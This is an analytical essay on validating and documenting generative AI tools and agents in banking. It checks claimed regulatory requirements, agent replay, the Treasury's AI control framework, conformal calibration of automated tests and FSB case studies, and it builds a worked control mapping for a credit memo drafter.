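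Their "cross-provider validation" is an example of a control that measures something other than its name suggests. They report that consistent behaviour carries over between a local computer and the cloud, but they ran Qwen only on the local computer and Granite only in the cloud. The test therefore measured each model's consistency in one place. A bank that wanted to move its drafter from its own machines to a supplier's would have to run the same model on both and compare the memos.

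### Checking the claimed requirements

Khatchadourian and Franco write that the FSB "requires", the BIS "mandates" and the CFTC "demands" particular things, and they match a set of controls to each. They give no page numbers for the quotations. The table compares each claim with the texts they cite.

| Claimed requirement | Texts cited | What those texts support | Does the control fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
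| FSB: "consistent and traceable decision-making" | FSB reports of 2017 and 2024 | Analysis of risks to financial stability, with no requirements for firms | Partly. Stored prompts and fingerprints make an output traceable, but temperature zero does not ensure that similar customers get similar decisions |
| BIS: "clear accountability across the AI lifecycle" | Two papers by staff of its Financial Stability Institute, 2021 and 2024 | Accountability is a theme that staff found in many authorities' texts, but the staff cannot mandate anything | No. A list of software versions does not identify the person responsible |
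| CFTC: "proper documentation of AI system outcomes" | Staff Letter 24-17 and an advisory committee's report | The letter restates existing duties and contains no general demand to document AI outputs | Partly. The records would help a firm show that it met its other duties |

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) entry is overstated. The FSB's June draft summarizes the four weak points identified in its 2024 report as dependence on a few suppliers, correlated markets, cyber risk, and problems with models, data and governance. Variation between runs could fall under the last of these, but that does not amount to a requirement of consistent decisions. The study appeared before the FSB wrote its twelve practices, which come closer to such a requirement but are voluntary.

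The CFTC entry is the weakest. Khatchadourian and Franco describe the letter in their references as guidelines on digital assets and AI, but it does not cover digital assets. They also refer to the CFTC's focus on "audit trails and explainability", but staff did not mention explainability in the letter. A compliance officer who copied this row would promise the CFTC something it had not asked for, and might overlook the duties that staff did list, such as timely settlement.

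The mapping to SR 11-7 was better supported, because the 2011 guidance called for independent validation, monitoring and documentation. That row went out of date after about five months, when the agencies replaced the guidance. Each row of a mapping should therefore record the date and version of the text it cites.

Their 5% tolerance for numbers that differ between runs also needs checking. They attribute it to accounting standards on materiality. Accountants do use 5% as a rule of thumb, but in 1999 SEC staff warned companies in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 not to rely on a percentage alone, because a small misstatement can turn a loss into a profit. In a credit memo, a 5% difference in debt could decide whether a borrower has broken a loan condition. If the loan allows debt of up to four times earnings, a company at 3.9 times complies, but 5% more debt would put it over the limit, at about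 4.1 times.

### Replaying what an agent did

An agent is harder to check for repeatability than a text generator because it can reach the same result by different routes. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) defines a replay as running the agent again under a stated configuration and then comparing the run with stored records. It offers a framework for comparing replays at several levels.

Suppose our bank had an agent that investigates suspicious payments, and staff ran it three times on the same alert.

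| Run | Tools used, in order | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer record, sanctions list, payment history | Escalate |
| 2 | Sanctions list, customer record, payment history | Escalate |
| 3 | Customer record, payment history | Escalate |

All three decisions agree, so a bank that compares decisions would report 100% consistency. Only runs 1 and 2 used the same set of tools, and no two runs called their tools in the same order. The order probably does not matter here, but the missing sanctions check in run 3 matters a great deal, and comparing decisions would not reveal it. The paper reports on 12 configurations in two synthetic workflows, one in compliance and one in data operations, where the choice of comparison changed how the same trials were described. Because the workflows are synthetic, a bank cannot use the results to estimate how often its own agent would vary.

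Two runs of an agent can call the same tools and still differ, for example if one run looks up the wrong customer. A bank should therefore also compare the inputs the agent gave each tool.

The bank must also decide what the tools return during a replay. If staff replay a March alert in June with live tools, the agent gets June's sanctions list, and a different decision may be correct. If they give the agent the stored March responses, any change comes from the agent or the computers that run it. *Replayable Financial Agents* treats the two kinds of replay as answers to different questions. An examiner who wants to know why the bank cleared a payment in March needs the stored responses, which the bank has only if it decided in advance to keep them.

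Agreement between runs is separate from what the paper calls evidence-conditioned faithfulness, which is whether the information available during a run supports the statements in the output. The agent could make the same false statement in all three runs, for example that the customer had two earlier alerts when the payment history showed none.

### Ready-made control lists

A bank does not have to write its whole control mapping from scratch. In February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, along with a glossary of AI terms. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit group of financial firms, developed the framework with more than 100 financial institutions. It adapts the National Institute of Standards and Technology's general AI risk framework to finance and contains 230 control objectives.

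A control objective is the result a control should achieve, and the firm chooses how to achieve it. A questionnaire places each firm in one of four stages of AI adoption, and firms at an early stage have fewer objectives to meet. Accompanying material gives examples of controls and evidence. The framework is voluntary. The Treasury does not examine banks itself, but the OCC, one of its bureaus, does.

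The framework mostly helps a bank avoid leaving something out. It helps less with choosing measures and thresholds, because its objectives have to be general enough to suit both a chatbot and a trading model. For example, our bank could meet an objective to detect declining performance by using the population stability index for the loan score and a nightly run on 50 files for the memo drafter, but it would have to work out both tests, and what counts as failing them, on its own. The number of objectives is also a risk. If a bank with 31 AI tools treated 80 of the 230 objectives as specific to each tool, it would have 2,480 entries to fill in, and many would probably end up as "results satisfactory".

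Published methods for validating generative AI are narrower but go deeper. In *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024), Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues describe one for systems that answer questions from a bank's own documents. Sudjianto previously led model risk management at Wells Fargo. The method has three main steps:

- Software groups the documents by topic and generates test questions from every group, so that the test does not consist only of the most common questions.
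- It scores each answer by comparing meanings. A program converts the question, the source passages and the answer into lists of numbers called embeddings, in which texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An answer that is far from its sources is suspect.
- People grade a sample of the answers, and the bank uses their grades to calibrate the automatic scores.

The calibration step uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to set a limit on future ones. Suppose loan officers grade 500 answers and reject 100. The bank sets its pass mark at a score that only 4 of the 100 rejected answers exceeded. If new answers resemble the graded ones, an unacceptable answer has at most about a 5% chance of passing automatically. The bank sends everything below the mark to a person.

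This is better evidence than a raw score, because an examiner can check the 500 grades and repeat the calculation. The guarantee no longer holds if the documents change, for instance if the bank starts lending to farms when the graded answers were all about shops. Embeddings are also poor at distinguishing numbers. "Revenue rose to $437 million" and "revenue rose to $412 million" have very similar meanings, so the bank would still need to compare the figures in credit memos directly.

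### What firms' own examples show

The Financial Stability Board's (FSB's) case studies are the most visible examples of how firms justify their AI, and other firms may be tempted to copy them into their own mappings. The regional bank's "AI Approver Assistant" for small-business lending, which extracts figures and drafts a credit narrative, is the closest to our memo drafter. The FSB's June draft reports on the assistant's speed and gives its extraction accuracy as over 80%. It also reports that credit approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material, and that the system matched manual reviewers at spotting inconsistent data and possible signs of fraud in all test cases.

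If extraction were exactly 80% accurate, a memo that relied on fifteen extracted facts would contain three wrong ones on average, so the approvers' checks matter more than the drafting. The draft does not give the number of test cases. If there were 20, a perfect match would be compatible with a true rate of about 84%. The case is useful as a description of a sensible pilot, but it would be a poor source for a threshold.

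Outcomes can be misleading, as in the case of a large regional bank that uses machine learning to identify small businesses running short of cash. In 2022 the models identified over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. The bank contacted at-risk borrowers, offered some of them new terms, and reports that over 80% of those identified avoided default.

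Suppose the bank has 10,000 such loans and 200 default. The models flag 950 borrowers, including 190 of the 200, or 95%. The other 760, 80% of those flagged, never default. These are roughly the published figures, and they would be the same if the bank's calls had made no difference, because a borrower who was flagged by mistake looks the same in the data as one whom a call kept from defaulting. The bank may well have helped many borrowers. To show this, it could compare borrowers it called at once with similar ones it called a few weeks later.

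DIGIT takes from the final report the case of a life insurer whose testers manipulated its AI agents. This example differs from the others because the firm reported a failure. It would help to know how many attempts the testers needed, but an insurer that limits its agents' permissions after such a test can show an examiner the original attempt, the change and a repeat of the same attempt, which together are very easy to check.

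GFMA asked the FSB not to let its practices and case studies become prescriptive, and wanted the cases presented as illustrations rather than preferred approaches. It made the same point about the draft's references to dedicated AI inventory tools and particular cyber security frameworks. It also asked the FSB to confirm that firms can use existing controls that already achieve the intended result, and it did not want the passages on explainability to become a general limit on opaque models.

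Large banks have an interest in fewer requirements, but the case studies support GFMA on this point. An examiner who expected every bank to match "over 80% accuracy" would be enforcing a number without knowing what the first bank measured, on how many documents, or whether 80% was good enough for its purpose. The weakness of GFMA's position is that examples without detail are also of little use to the firms they are meant to help. Firms could publish their test sizes and error counts, and supervisors could still choose not to treat the results as a standard.

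GFMA also notes that the big AI suppliers each have their own safety controls, audit logs and control interfaces, which do not transfer from one supplier to another. This makes a mapping harder to maintain. If our bank keeps a second language model from another supplier in reserve, it needs a second set of controls and evidence for the same requirements, so most columns of the mapping other than the requirement column would change.

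### A mapping for the memo drafter

The table below is one possible mapping for our bank's memo drafter. It has columns for the measure, the threshold and the remaining gap, which many mappings leave out. It also lists the legal force of each text so that readers can distinguish suggestions from rules.

| Text and its force | What it contains | Control | Measure | Threshold | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
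| Regulation B; binding | Specific reasons for refusing credit, which larger companies get if they ask in writing | The credit committee records its own reasons when it decides | Reasons sent to applicants that match the committee's record, in a sample of 50 | All 50 | The committee may have relied on an error in the memo |
| SR 26-2; guidance that excludes generative AI | Comparison of outputs with outcomes, for the models it covers | Staff check fifteen facts in memos on 200 past files | Wrong or missing facts, out of 3,000 | At most 30, and none in total debt | Facts that nobody listed, such as a lawsuit |
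| OCC framework of November 2026; for examiners, with no expectations for banks | Human control, among sixteen components | Loan officers correct every draft | Planted errors that officers find, out of 50 | At least 42 | Real errors may be subtler than planted ones |
| Banking agencies' 2023 text on third parties; guidance | Monitoring of suppliers throughout the relationship | A nightly run on the same 50 files | Facts that differ from the previous night, out of 750 | At most 15 | A change in tone or judgement that leaves the facts alone |
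| FSB practice 9; voluntary | Testing, including whether a repeated query gives a different output (June draft) | Two runs of 200 files, a week apart | Files whose recommendation changes | At most 6 | Both runs may be wrong |
| FSB practice 8; voluntary | More explainable AI where feasible, or compensating controls | The drafter cites a page for each factual statement | Statements that the cited page supports, out of 300 | At least 294 | Why the drafter called the managers "stretched" |

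The bank chose all of these thresholds itself and should write down its reasons. Finding 42 of 50 planted errors puts the lower end of the 95% interval just above 70%, the catch rate the bank assumed when it decided one reviewer was enough. In the nightly run, about seven or eight facts normally differ. If the differences occur independently, chance alone would push the number above 15 about once in seven months, so false alarms will be too rare for staff to get used to ignoring them. Six changed recommendations in 200 files is 3%, but the true rate could be as high as 6%, so the bank should accept the threshold only if it is comfortable with 6%.

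Some of the bank's weakest evidence is for the only binding text. Finding no mismatches in a sample of 50 shows only that the mismatch rate is probably below about 7%. Since the bank refuses few large loans, it could check every refusal instead of a sample. It would make sense to do this before refining the tests for the voluntary practices.

The bank includes the SR 26-2 row to record that it borrowed the method by choice, since the guidance does not apply to the drafter. If an examiner later asks why the bank does not follow the rest of SR 26-2 for this system, the first column gives the reason.

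Two rows use the same 200 past files, so tuning the prompt to those files would weaken both tests. The bank should replace some of the files every quarter.

The bank also has to decide what happens when a result misses its threshold. Suppose officers find only 39 of the 50 planted errors. The bank might require a second reader for every memo on a loan above $20 million until officers pass a new test. The second reader would work from the borrower's file, not the draft. If the bank has agreed on this response in advance, the head of lending cannot easily argue that 39 is close enough. The bank then adds the result, the decision and the date of the new test to the evidence for that row.

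Someone also has to reread the texts. The row on suppliers cites guidance from 2023, and in September 2026 the agencies proposed a replacement. When they adopt a final version, the nightly run on 50 files will still be worth doing, but the bank will have to check whether the first two columns are still accurate.
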